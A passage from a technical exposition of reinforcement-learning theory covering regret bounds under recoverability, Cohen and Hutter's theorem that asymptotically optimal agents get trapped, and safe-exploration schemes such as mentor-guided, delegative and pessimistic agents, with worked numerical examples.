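The proof compares π with the policy πₘ that has the highest expected total reward over the first m steps. πₘ may differ for each m. Let ηₜ be the expected gap, on π's own history, between V_opt and the value of π. By assumption, ηₜ goes to zero.

By recoverability, the expected optimal value after following πₘ is within δₜ of the one after following π_μ, and the same is true of π. The two are therefore within 2δₜ of each other. Since no policy has a higher value than V_opt,

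E[V(πₘ, μ, h) under πₘ] ≤ E[V_opt(μ, h) under πₘ]

≤ E[V_opt(μ, h) under π] + 2δₜ

= E[V(π, μ, h) under π] + ηₜ + 2δₜ.

The first and last lines concern each policy's value on its own history. If we average such a value over histories, we get the discounted average of the rewards that the policy is expected to receive from step t on. Let dₖ be the expected reward of πₘ at step k minus that of π, and let

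Dₜ = (γₜdₜ + γₜ₊₁dₜ₊₁ + …)/Γₜ.

The inequality then gives Dₜ ≤ ηₜ + 2δₜ. The right-hand side goes to zero and does not depend on m, so for any ε > 0 there is a step t₀ such that Dₜ < ε for all t ≥ t₀ and all m.

### From discounted differences to a sum

Regret is the plain sum d₁ + … + dₘ, while the bound so far concerns discounted averages. Each difference can be recovered from two neighbouring averages:

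dₜ = (ΓₜDₜ − Γₜ₊₁Dₜ₊₁)/γₜ.

With a geometric discount of 0.99 this is dₜ = 100Dₜ − 99Dₜ₊₁. When we add up these equations from t₀ to m, most of the terms cancel and leave

100D_t₀ + (D_t₀₊₁ + … + Dₘ) − 99Dₘ₊₁.

The averages up to Dₘ are below ε, and Dₘ₊₁ is at least −1 because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most ε(m − t₀ + 100) + 99. This bound divided by m tends to ε, and ε can be as small as we like.

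For other discounts, the coefficient of Dₜ between t₀ and m is Γₜ(1/γₜ − 1/γₜ₋₁). It exists only if the weights are positive, and it is not negative because they decrease. A negative coefficient would be a problem, since the proof has no lower bound on Dₜ other than −1. The general result, which adapts an argument from Hutter, is

Rₘ ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)) · Hₘ(ε).

Suppose t₀ is 10,000 for ε = 0.01 and the discount is e^(−√t)/√t. After a million steps the three terms are 10,000, about 9,900 and about 9,400, so the average loss is at most about 0.03 per step. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, because t₀ depends on how fast the agent learns and how fast the environment allows it to recover, and neither condition bounds either speed.

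### Discounts with gaps or waves

If some steps have discount weight zero, the rewards at those steps don't affect whether an agent is optimal. A decreasing discount that reaches zero stays there, so an agent whose weights are zero after step 1,000 can pull a bandit's worst arm from then on and still be optimal.

Weights that go up and down cause a similar problem even if none of them is zero. For example, the discount could be e^(−√t)/√t with the weights of all even steps multiplied by 10. In each step the agent can either collect a reward of 0.5 or save, which gives 0 now and 0.6 in the next step. Saving at an odd step yields 10 · 0.6 = 6 units of weighted reward, while collecting twice yields only about 0.5 + 10 · 0.5 = 5.5. The optimal discounted policy therefore saves at every odd step almost from the start. It averages 0.3 per step instead of 0.5, so its regret grows by 0.2 per step,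 although the MDP is communicating and the horizon grows more slowly than t.

Hutter shows that slow oscillations in the discount can also keep the discounted value from converging to the average reward. His rewards are one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, with an average of 1/2. The discount (2 + cos(π√(2t)))/t² oscillates in step with these runs and gives more weight to the 0s, even though the weights of neighbouring steps become almost equal as t grows. Hutter gives the limit of the discounted value as 1/2 − 1/π, or about 0.18. For the discount as printed, it should be 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34, which still differs from 1/2.

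### How fast the horizon may grow

The condition on the horizon is also related to when discounted value and average reward agree. With the same rewards and a geometric discount, the value keeps oscillating between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the later runs are much longer than the agent's horizon. If the runs double in length instead, the average keeps oscillating. The value still converges to 1/2 under the discount 1/(t · ln² t), whose horizon grows roughly like t², because the agent looks ahead over more and more runs.

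Hutter proved that the pattern in these examples holds for decreasing discounts in general. If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to t, convergence of the average reward implies convergence of the discounted value. If it grows at most in proportion to t, convergence of the discounted value implies convergence of the average reward. The regret theorem uses discounted value to draw a conclusion about average reward, so it needs the second condition, which limits how fast the horizon can grow.

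Under some discounts, an asymptotically optimal agent can fail to have sublinear regret, even in a bandit with one arm that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 0. Suppose an agent with the discount 1/(t · ln² t) pulls the bad arm from step k to step 2k whenever k is about e^(n²) for a whole number n, and pulls the good arm at all other times. The bad phases from the nth onwards together make up only about 0.23/n of the remaining discount weight, so the agent is asymptotically optimal. But by the end of each bad phase, it has pulled the bad arm in at least half of its steps so far.

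The discount 1/t² works for Hutter's theorem for Bayes mixtures over ergodic MDPs, which needs a growing horizon. But it just fails to meet the condition of the regret theorem, because its horizon for ε = 0.01 is always about 99t. The last term of the bound is then about 101m, which makes the bound useless.

Leike and colleagues justify the exclusion by saying that an agent with such a horizon might infinitely often spend a constant fraction of it on exploration. This would lose much reward, but an agent that is optimal in mean can do it only with a probability that goes to zero, since otherwise its expected gap at the start of these phases would not vanish. The expected loss therefore also vanishes relative to t.

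A small change to the proof confirms that regret is still sublinear with the discount 1/t². Regret depends only on what πₘ does in the first m steps, so we may let πₘ switch to the optimal discounted policy after step m. By recoverability, Dₘ₊₁ is then at least −2δₘ₊₁ instead of −1. The last term of the sum, which is Dₘ₊₁ times about m, therefore becomes negligible relative to m. The same argument works for any decreasing discount whose quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to t.

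Thompson sampling thus has sublinear regret in recoverable environments under 1/t² too. This is consistent with its failure to be weakly optimal in the locked environment, where it completes infinitely many long, useless runs. Regret is an expected value, and the probability that such a run is under way at step t goes to zero.

### An optimal policy with linear regret

Without recoverability, even an agent that has nothing to learn can have linear regret. Suppose that the first action decides everything. One option pays 1 at the first step and 0.4 at every later step, and the other pays 0 and then 0.6 forever. With a geometric discount of 0.8, the two values are

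0.2 · 1 + 0.8 · 0.4 = 0.52 and 0.2 · 0 + 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48.

The optimal discounted policy takes the first option. After m steps it has collected 1 + 0.4(m − 1), while the other option would have brought 0.6(m − 1), so from step 6 on its regret is

0.2(m − 1) − 1.

This is 198.8 after 1,000 steps. The environment is not recoverable because, from the second step on, the value is 0.4 after one choice and 0.6 after the other. The definition takes the absolute difference because the optimal discounted policy can, as here, make the choice that leads to the lower value.

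In this case, a more patient agent would choose the second option, which is better for every γ above 5/6. But for any fixed γ we can recreate the problem by lengthening the opening phase, which has to last 19 steps for γ = 0.99. A growing horizon doesn't help either, because the agent chooses at step 1, when its horizon is still short. Under the discount e^(−√t)/√t, the first reward has about 39 per cent of the total weight, and the agent again takes the option that gives a reward of 1 immediately.

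Leike and colleagues call recoverability necessary because regret may otherwise be linear even for the optimal policy. The theorem does fail if the assumption is dropped, but regret isn't linear in every environment that lacks the property. For example, the two-state MDP is not recoverable under a geometric discount of 0.99, but its optimal discounted policy moves to state 2 at once and has no regret.

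### Sublinear regret without asymptotic optimality

The converse of the theorem is false. In the earlier bandit with arms that give rewards 0 and 1, now with a geometric discount, suppose the agent pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After a million steps it has pulled the bad arm 20 times, so its regret is only 20. But whenever it is about to pull that arm, its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimum. This happens infinitely often, so the gap does not converge to zero.

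Leike notes that the example doesn't rule out weak asymptotic optimality. The agent is weakly optimal because each bad pull adds at most 1 to the sum of the gaps, so the average gap goes to zero.

With the discount e^(−√t)/√t, single bad pulls no longer matter in the long run, but an agent still fails in the same way if it pulls the bad arm for a whole effective horizon at each power of two. Its regret grows only like √m. Under the discount 1/t², no such example exists for this bandit, because the average reward converges if and only if the discounted value does.

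### How the conditions differ

Neither sense of recoverability implies the other. The coin toss between heaven and hell is recoverable only in the discounted sense. The infinite row of arms with one-step descent, where only arm 0 gives reward, is recoverable only in the other sense. An agent that has climbed for 10,000 steps needs another 10,000 to return to arm 0, but under the discount function e^(−√t)/√t its horizon by then is only about 942 steps, so the highest value it can achieve is practically 0.

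The discounted sense thus ties the permitted recovery time to the agent's horizon, while value-stability ties the permitted loss to the agent's age. Suppose that after t bad steps an agent needs t^(3/4) steps without reward to recover, which is 1,000 steps at t = 10,000. Value-stability permits this loss. Under the discount e^(−√t)/√t, the agent loses 99 per cent of the value at step 10,000, and the share rises with t. Under 1/t², it loses about 9 per cent at step 10,000 and 3 per cent at step 1,000,000. Recoverability is therefore harder to satisfy with the slower-growing horizon that the theorem requires than with the horizon of 1/t².

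| Condition | What the agent must be able to regain | How fast | Under which policy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic (finite MDP) | every state | no limit in the definition, but the expected time is finite | some policy, such as random play | any countable class has a self-optimizing policy; with a growing horizon, the Bayes-optimal policy for the class is one |
| Recoverable, average-reward sense | the best upper average reward | no limit | some policy, which may depend on the history | one policy attains the best upper average throughout any countable class |
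| Value-stable | the reward level of an optimal policy | with a loss that grows more slowly than the number of bad steps | some policy, which may depend on the history | any countable class has a self-optimizing policy |
| Recoverable, discounted sense | the expected optimal discounted value | with a loss that vanishes as t grows | the optimal discounted policy from step t on | every policy that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret, if the discount meets the theorem's conditions |

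Unlike strict ergodicity, all four conditions require only that a suitable policy can make up for the past. Only the discounted condition gives a guarantee for a whole family of agents. Its regret theorem applies to any agent that is already optimal in mean, and requires the condition only in the environment the agent is actually in. The other results show that a good policy exists for a class of environments if every environment in the class meets the relevant condition.

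## What asymptotic optimality leads to when traps exist

In a recoverable environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean also has low regret, under suitable discounts. In an environment with traps, an agent may have to enter a trap to be asymptotically optimal. The two versions of the "quit" example show why. In both, staying in state 2 gives a reward of 0.9 per step, but the absorbing state 3 gives 1 per step in one version and 0 in the other.

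Suppose an agent is asymptotically optimal in both versions. If state 3 gives 1, an agent that never quits stays about 0.1 below the optimum forever, so this agent must eventually quit with probability 1. Until it quits, it receives the same percepts in both versions and therefore acts the same way in both. So it also quits with probability 1 if state 3 gives 0.

Leike stated the principle informally in 2016, in wording suggested by Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) turned this into a theorem about agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Agents designed for low regret in ergodic MDPs were already well known to fall into traps if there are any, as UCRL2 does when it tries "quit". The same effect is more surprising for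 asymptotic optimality because it is a much weaker requirement than low regret.

### Events that stay within reach

The theorem concerns events that the agent repeatedly has a chance to bring about. An event is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent enters state 3. A context is a set of finite histories, such as all those that end in state 2, and it is decidable if a program can check which histories belong to it. An event E is accessible infinitely often if there are a decidable context, a computable deterministic policy, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0 such that:

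- The context occurs infinitely often.
- Each time it occurs, following the policy for the next k steps would make E happen with probability at least ε, independently of earlier attempts.

If no such combination exists, E becomes inaccessible.

The theorem also assumes that the true environment μ contains no heaven. For the agent's policy π, this means that with probability 1

lim sup V(π, μ, h) < 1 as t → ∞.

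The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as such rewards don't fill nearly all of its effective horizon. Whether an environment meets the assumption can therefore depend on the discount. Suppose the rewards are 1s and 0s in alternating blocks that double in length. Under a geometric discount, the value gets arbitrarily close to 1 at the start of the long blocks of 1s. Under γₜ = 1/t², it never rises much above 2/3, because the next block of 0s also counts toward the value.

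Under the no-heaven assumption, Cohen and Hutter prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then every event will, with probability 1, happen or become inaccessible.

They apply the theorem to the agent's own destruction. Because the theorem covers any event, they leave the exact definition of destruction open. It could mean, for example, that all future rewards are 0 or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it perceives. They call the agent incapacitated if its destruction has become inaccessible.

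In the "quit" example, an agent in state 1 or 2 can always reach state 3 within two steps, so it can't lose that option before taking it. A strongly optimal agent therefore enters state 3 with probability 1. If state 2 gave a reward of 1 instead of 0.9, the environment would contain a heaven, and the agent could stay there forever because no other option could be better.

In an ergodic MDP, the theorem implies that the agent visits every state and tries every action, which is harmless because the agent can always come back.

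### The "try everything" lemma

The proof depends on the following lemma. For any decidable context that occurs infinitely often, any computable deterministic policy and any number m, with probability 1 a strongly optimal agent infinitely often follows that policy for m steps starting from that context.

The first example replaces a single action, "quit" in state 2, with "gamble", which gives no reward for one step and leads to state 3 with probability 0.01. Otherwise the agent remains in state 2. State 3 gives a reward of 0 forever.

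1. For each n, let νₙ be an environment that copies μ until the agent has gambled n times, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. A program that simulates μ and counts the gambles can also simulate νₙ. So νₙ is computable, and the agent must be asymptotically optimal in it.

2. Suppose that in μ, with positive probability, the agent gambles exactly n − 1 times although it is in state 2 infinitely often. Before the nth gamble, μ and νₙ give the same percepts with the same probabilities. The agent therefore behaves this way with the same probability in νₙ.

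3. In νₙ, one more gamble would bring a reward of 1 forever, so the optimal value is 1 whenever the agent is in state 2. On the histories where the agent never gambles again, the probability that it will do so goes to zero. Its own value in νₙ therefore approaches its value in μ, which stays below 1 by some margin because μ contains no heaven.

4. The gap in νₙ then fails to vanish with positive probability, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. So the agent can't stop after n − 1 gambles while it is still able to gamble. Since this is true for every n, it never stops of its own accord.

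Cohen and Hutter treat the two values in the third step as equal. For an agent that acts at random, the values may only converge, but convergence is enough for the argument.

The proof extends to longer runs one step at a time. Suppose the agent completes the first m − 1 steps of a run infinitely often, but completes the whole run only n − 1 times. In a copy of μ that gives reward 1 forever after the nth complete run, the agent is then infinitely often one step away from that permanent reward and doesn't take the step, so the gap again doesn't go to zero.

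The theorem follows from the lemma. If E is accessible infinitely often, the agent attempts it infinitely many times, and the probability that E hasn't happened after N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent risk, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts, about 0.7 per cent for 500, and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

### Exploring ever more rarely

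*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) states that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, but the lemma implies only that the probability of exploring at any given step must go to zero over time.

Cohen and Hutter use a bandit whose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. A strongly optimal agent must choose the worse arm infinitely often, but with a probability that goes to zero. A probability of 1/t at step t meets both requirements. The agent then pulls the worse arm about 14 times in the first million steps and about 14 more by step 10¹². With a probability of 1/t², the expected number of pulls of the worse arm is only about 1.6 in total, so at some point the agent stops choosing it for good.

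An agent therefore can't avoid the theorem by exploring less and less often. As long as each attempt to explore carries a risk of at least ε, the agent survives with positive probability only if it has some chance of stopping after finitely many attempts, and then it is not strongly optimal.

### The version for weakly optimal agents

A context occurs regularly if the share of steps at which it occurs stays above some positive level in the long run. An event is regularly accessible if it meets the definition above with a context that occurs regularly. For a weakly optimal agent, Cohen and Hutter conclude that every event happens or becomes not regularly accessible, again with probability 1 and under the no-heaven assumption.

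Suppose a trapdoor opens only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A strongly optimal agent eventually goes through it. A weakly optimal agent can decline every time if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the time step t. The possible loss is large only within an effective horizon of each opening, and the share of steps that close to an opening goes to zero.

The proof for weakly optimal agents works for single actions but has a gap for longer runs. It shows that the agent can't regularly turn back one step before heaven, and then concludes that the agent does so only finitely often, which doesn't follow.

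If the horizon grows without limit, a different argument fills the gap. The share of the remaining discount weight taken up by any run of fixed length then goes to zero. The context occurs regularly, and each time the agent forgoes almost the full value of heaven at the start of the run. With a geometric discount of 0.99 and a value of at most 0.9, the same argument covers runs of up to ten steps, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, but does not settle longer runs.

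A similar argument applies to agents that are optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling. If the gap has a positive probability of staying large at a positive share of all steps, the expected gap can't go to zero.

### A Bayes-optimal agent that stops exploring

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and Hutter consider this reasonable given their theorem, and they illustrate it with a simplified Bayesian agent.

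The agent has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, and time starts at step 0. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. In environment νᵢ, action 1 gives 0 before step i and 1 from step i on. In ν_∞ it always gives 0. The prior weights are

w(ν_∞) = 1/2 and w(νᵢ) = 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)),

so ν₀ has weight 1/4.

An agent that never takes action 1 has a value of 0.5. Suppose instead that it takes action 1 at step 0 and returns to action 0 for good if it receives nothing. With probability 1/4 it receives 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step and then receives 1/2 per step, so the value is

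0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875.

Never exploring is therefore not Bayes-optimal.

Now suppose that the agent takes action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. This rules out every νᵢ with i ≤ 100. The remaining νᵢ had a total prior weight of 1/204, so the posterior weight of ν_∞ is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/204) = 102/103.

If the agent tries action 1 again at any later step, its value is at most 0.45 in ν_∞ and 1 in the other environments. The average is at most

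(102/103) · 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 it gets from action 0. Taking action 0 provides no new evidence, so this comparison never changes and the agent never explores again. If the true environment is ν₁₀₀₀, it receives half of the available reward from step 1,000 on.

After a failure at step t, the environments where action 1 can still succeed have a total weight of 1/(t + 3), so by the same bound another attempt has a value of at most 0.45 + 0.55/(t + 3). This is below 0.5 for every t above 8, so a failure at step 9 is enough to make the agent give up.

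### Caution that comes from the prior

These results depend on the prior weight of one half for ν_∞. If we reduce it to 0.001 and scale up the other weights to match, an agent that fails at step 100 still puts a weight of about 0.91 on environments where action 1 will eventually succeed. If it waits until step 202 and tries again, it succeeds with probability 0.45. The value of the attempt at that point is about 0.70, so the agent explores again. The bound doesn't rule out further attempts until the agent has failed at about step 10,000.

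The agent in this example loses only one step of reward by exploring, but the prior has the same influence when the loss is permanent. In the original "quit" example, a Bayes-optimal agent never quits if it considers the two versions equally likely, but it does quit if it is 95 per cent sure that state 3 gives a reward of 1. If state 3 actually gives 0, the agent that quit is trapped, even though it followed the Bayes-optimal policy.

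Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior shows that Bayes-optimality alone doesn't make an agent careful. For any computable policy and any ε > 0, some version of this prior brings AIXI's initial value within ε of that policy's value in every environment. The policy that AIXI imitates can be timid or reckless.

Leike reports that nobody has found a satisfactory way to exclude such priors by choosing a natural universal computer to define the prior. In 2010, Müller tried to weight universal computers by how easily they simulate one another, but the stationary distribution this requires does not exist.

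### Destroyed, incapacitated or neither

The conclusion is that an asymptotically optimal agent is killed or incapacitated. The title of the revised paper, which Cohen, Carpenter Catt and Hutter published with the IEEE, includes both outcomes: *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Suppose that state 2 has another action, which leads permanently to a cell with a reward of 0.3 per step. A strongly optimal agent eventually enters either the cell or state 3. If it enters the cell first, it can no longer reach state 3 and is incapacitated in the paper's sense, although it still collects some reward.

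An event can also become inaccessible without any harm to the agent. Suppose that the agent gets better at gambling, so that its nth gamble leads to state 3 with probability 1/(n + 1)². It survives infinitely many gambles with probability

(3/4) · (8/9) · (15/16) · … = 1/2.

State 3 counts as inaccessible here because no fixed ε works for infinitely many attempts, yet the surviving agent can do everything it could before. The revised paper concedes that destruction may become inaccessible for reasons unrelated to real incapacitation. It also notes the opposite problem, that an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine, in which case losing the original would arguably not destroy the agent.

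The theorem also does not specify how long the agent will survive. If an agent gambles with probability 1/t at step t and each gamble carries a 1 per cent risk, it has about an 87 per cent chance of surviving the first million steps. Its chance of survival falls to one half only after about 10³⁰ steps. Because asymptotic optimality places no constraint on any finite number of steps, an agent could satisfy it and still do nothing for the first billion. Such an agent would be safe for a long time, but the guarantee would not cover its performance during that time.

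### How large the class has to be

In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen and Hutter state their results for agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. A commenter on Cohen's forum post of the same title objected that these environments include worlds where the laws of physics suddenly change, and that someone who knows they won't change doesn't need to explore so exhaustively. Cohen replied that we are only fairly sure they won't change, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty also force us either to forgo knowledge or to risk destruction.

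The objection is correct about the theorem. If an agent's class contains no environment where "quit" leads to anything good, the agent can be asymptotically optimal in the class and never quit. But the proof doesn't require all computable environments, only the true environment and copies of it in which the nth attempt at some act leads to heaven. For "quit", two environments are enough.

An asymptotically optimal agent has to succeed in each of these environments, even one with a prior probability of one in a billion. A Bayes-optimal agent instead weighs that probability against the risk.

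### Which assumption to give up

Cohen and Hutter's main lesson concerns the assumption of ergodicity, which they compare with the assumption that noise is normally distributed. Algorithms that assume normal noise often do only slightly worse with real noise, but an algorithm designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in a real one because it disregards the possibility of such failure. The theorem partly justifies assuming ergodicity by showing how poor a learner's prospects are otherwise. But Cohen and Hutter think the assumption may have misled researchers who design exploration strategies for dangerous environments, and that the field of safe exploration has to decide what it is trying to achieve. They point out that parents try to keep a child's environment nearly ergodic, allowing the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck.

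One can also conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal. An agent can fail to achieve it by never testing a possibly better option, but not by suffering a permanent loss. The authors regard it as undesirable for this reason. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI's lack of asymptotic optimality as an issue that added exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate. In an environment with traps, this exploration would make the agent take the risks that the theorem describes.

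The two readings are compatible, but the second leaves open what to aim for instead. Leike has reservations about asymptotic optimality but considers it the only attainable, nontrivial and prior-independent notion of optimality for general environments.

In the forum discussion, one commenter asked why the paper doesn't recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered that a Bayes-optimal agent strikes a better balance between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily the right balance, since almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior. Another commenter asked for a weaker guarantee that would still be useful in proofs. Cohen had no really good answer and suggested only the paper's result about an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

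## Guarantees from mentors and caution in place of recoverability

An agent in the heaven-and-hell example can't find out which first action is right by trying one, but it could by watching a mentor who knows the environment. If the mentor takes the first action, the agent reaches heaven in both environments, and the impossibility result no longer applies. This guarantee depends on an assumption about the mentor instead of one about the environment.

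*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways around this example into three groups. Most work assumes that the agent can make up for any error, or uses a measure, such as asymptotic optimality, that doesn't count past errors. Some work gives the agent knowledge in advance, for example a list of dangerous actions or a safe policy. The rest lets the agent ask for help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) argues that for any task a person can do, the necessary knowledge already exists, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down. An agent that watches a person act can use this knowledge without a formal description.

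### Mentee

After their theorem about the destruction of asymptotically optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues present Mentee, an agent that leaves all exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the Bayes-optimal action itself. It has one prior over all computable environments and another over the policies that the mentor might be following. Both priors have finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn.

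Mentee uses almost the same rule as Inq to decide when to explore. It defers to the mentor with probability

β = Σ over m ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ k < m of [1/(m²(m + 1))] · min{1, (η/m) · G(m, k)},

where η is a constant and G(m, k) is the amount of information that, k steps ago, the agent expected to gain from watching the mentor for m steps. The weights for each m add up to 1/(m(m + 1)), and these add up to 1, so β is never above 1.

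The older estimates give the agent a chance of completing a demonstration once it has begun. Suppose three steps of the mentor's behaviour would be very informative. The corresponding term is then 1/36, and the same estimate contributes another 1/36 at each of the next two steps. The mentor therefore takes all three steps with probability at least 1/36³, or about 1 in 47,000, and this bound doesn't shrink as the agent gets older.

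For discounts with a bounded horizon, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, β goes to zero and the value of Mentee's policy is in the limit at least as high as that of the mentor's. β goes to zero because, if it kept returning to some fixed positive level, the mentor would give infinitely many informative demonstrations and the agent would gain infinite information, which the finite entropy rules out.

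Once β is close to zero, Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor. It can then predict the results of the mentor's policy, and it can predict the results of its own policy because it observes them. Since its own policy has the highest value under the mixture, that policy can't remain worse than the mentor's in the true environment.

The first proof also gives a rough idea of how long the mentor may have to help. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely environments and 100 equally likely mentor policies, so the entropy is ln 100,000, or about 11.5, and let η be 0.1. On average over all combinations, the one-step term of β is then 0.1 or more on at most 58 steps. For any particular environment and mentor, the bound is 100,000 times as large, or about 5.8 million steps.

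An agent that always defers also matches its mentor, but it takes up all the mentor's time and can never do better. Mentee can outperform its mentor because it uses what it learns from the demonstrations to plan for itself. This planning also puts it at risk. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only its exploration is safe, and that it may destroy itself while exploiting if its beliefs generalize badly.

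The "quit" example shows how this can happen. Suppose Mentee is 95 per cent sure that state 3 gives a reward of 1, when it gives 0. The mentor knows the reward is 0 and never quits. Mentee updates its beliefs about the mentor and the environment separately, so it learns nothing about state 3 from the mentor's refusal to quit. It learns to predict the mentor perfectly, and then quits because it expects 0.95 from quitting and 0.9 from staying. Both theorems still hold, because they compare Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's own history, and the mentor would also receive 0 in state 3.

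### A gridworld with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee against BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and its own mentor on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. A single step in a trap cancelled the expected reward from 40 steps at a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random.

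The agents initially gave equal probability to each cell being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. They planned six steps ahead using an approximate search with 1,200 samples and a discount factor of 0.99. Mentee assumed that in each cell the mentor chose uniformly from some set of directions. There are 15 such sets per cell, and so 15¹⁰⁰ possible policies, but Mentee could treat each cell separately.

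Over 20 runs, Mentee had a higher average reward than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor and deferred to it on about 6.7 ± 2.5 per cent of steps. Cohen and colleagues report similar results with other random seeds. They add that the mentor sometimes led Mentee away from a dispenser, and that the approximate search made Mentee slow to return.

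The experiment shows that a safe but aimless mentor can be enough for an agent to learn where the reward is. But only Mentee had help from someone who knew where the traps were. The comparison did not include a Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor, or another agent that asks for help, so it doesn't show how much of Mentee's advantage came from its rule for deferring to the mentor.

### Delegative reinforcement learning

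Kosoy's agent, unlike Mentee, treats the adviser's behaviour as evidence about which actions are safe. It has N equally likely hypotheses, each specifying the transition probabilities of a finite MDP and the adviser's policy. The agent knows the reward of every state from the start.

Kosoy assumes that the adviser is ε-sane, meaning that it never takes an action that reduces the best value attainable in the long run, and that in every state it takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. Such an adviser may be far from optimal. In a bandit, for example, where no action does lasting damage, an adviser that chooses arms at random is ε-sane if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to this adviser would have linear regret, so the agent has to learn to act for itself.

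The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling that draws a new hypothesis every T steps. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates to the adviser and learns from what the adviser does. The agent also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, because otherwise even a very unlikely hypothesis could make it delegate forever.

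In the heaven-and-hell example, the agent delegates its first action because neither action is safe under both hypotheses. The adviser takes the right action, and the agent knows its environment after a single delegation.

The "quit" example takes longer. Suppose "quit" leads permanently to a state with reward 1 under one hypothesis and to a state with reward 0 under the other. The adviser quits 10 per cent of the time under the first hypothesis and never under the second. Whenever the agent draws the first hypothesis, quitting is optimal under that hypothesis but unsafe under the second, so the agent delegates. Each time the adviser stays, the odds of the first hypothesis fall by a tenth. With η = 0.01, the agent discards this hypothesis after 44 such steps and never quits. If the first hypothesis is true, the adviser still stays 44 times in a row with probability 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1 per cent,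 and the agent then wrongly rules out quitting.

Kosoy measures regret by the discounted reward lost from the first step on, compared with the best policy for the true MDP, so falling into a trap counts in full. Leaving out a constant factor, the average regret over the N hypotheses is at most

ηN + τ/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N/η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N/η²) · (1/ε + A),

where A is the number of actions and τ measures how costly errors outside traps can be, much like the span of the bias. The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis and the second the cost of starting a new policy in each interval. The third covers the reward lost by following the wrong hypothesis, and the fourth the cost of delegating.

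If η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4). Measured in total reward, the regret is then of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4), out of about 1/(1 − γ). The number of delegations is typically of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

| Time scale 1/(1 − γ) | Total regret | Average loss per step | Delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10³ | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 0.01 | 100 |
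| 10¹² | 10⁹ | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The table leaves out factors that can be large. With 10 hypotheses, 2 actions, ε = 0.1 and τ = 10, the worst-case bound has a factor of about 132 in front of (1 − γ)^(1/4). Even with a constant of 1, the bound is vacuous until the time scale exceeds about 300 million steps.

The agent delegates only when its remaining hypotheses disagree about what the adviser might do, so it expects to gain information of at least order ηε from each delegation. It starts with only ln N to learn, so it can delegate only about ln N/(ηε) times.

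The guarantee requires finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and one of the hypotheses must be true. The agent must also know γ in advance, because η and T depend on it, so the theorem describes a different agent for each time scale. The assumption that the adviser never enters a trap is also strict. If the adviser takes a fatal action once in a million steps, the agent counts that action as safe and may take it at the next opportunity.

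### Pessimism

A Bayes-optimal agent takes a fatal risk if the expected gain is high enough. The pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter proposed in 2020 instead collects its most probable environments until their combined posterior weight exceeds a chosen level, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward among them.

Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure that state 3 gives a reward of 1. At a level of 0.99, it has to consider both versions. Quitting is worth 0 in the worse one, so the agent stays and earns 0.9. At a level of 0.9, it considers only the more probable version and quits. Its caution therefore protects it only from dangers with enough posterior weight to enter the set.

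Pessimism also discourages an agent from trying anything unfamiliar, so this agent relies on a mentor for exploration, as Mentee does. Cohen and Hutter show that, in the limit, its value is at least the mentor's, and that it defers to the mentor less and less. They also show that, under an assumption about its class of environments, a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. The second result limits the damage from the agent's own decisions, which Mentee's theorems don't. As Plaut and colleagues point out, the guarantee about reward again takes past errors as given.

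### When familiarity decides whether to ask

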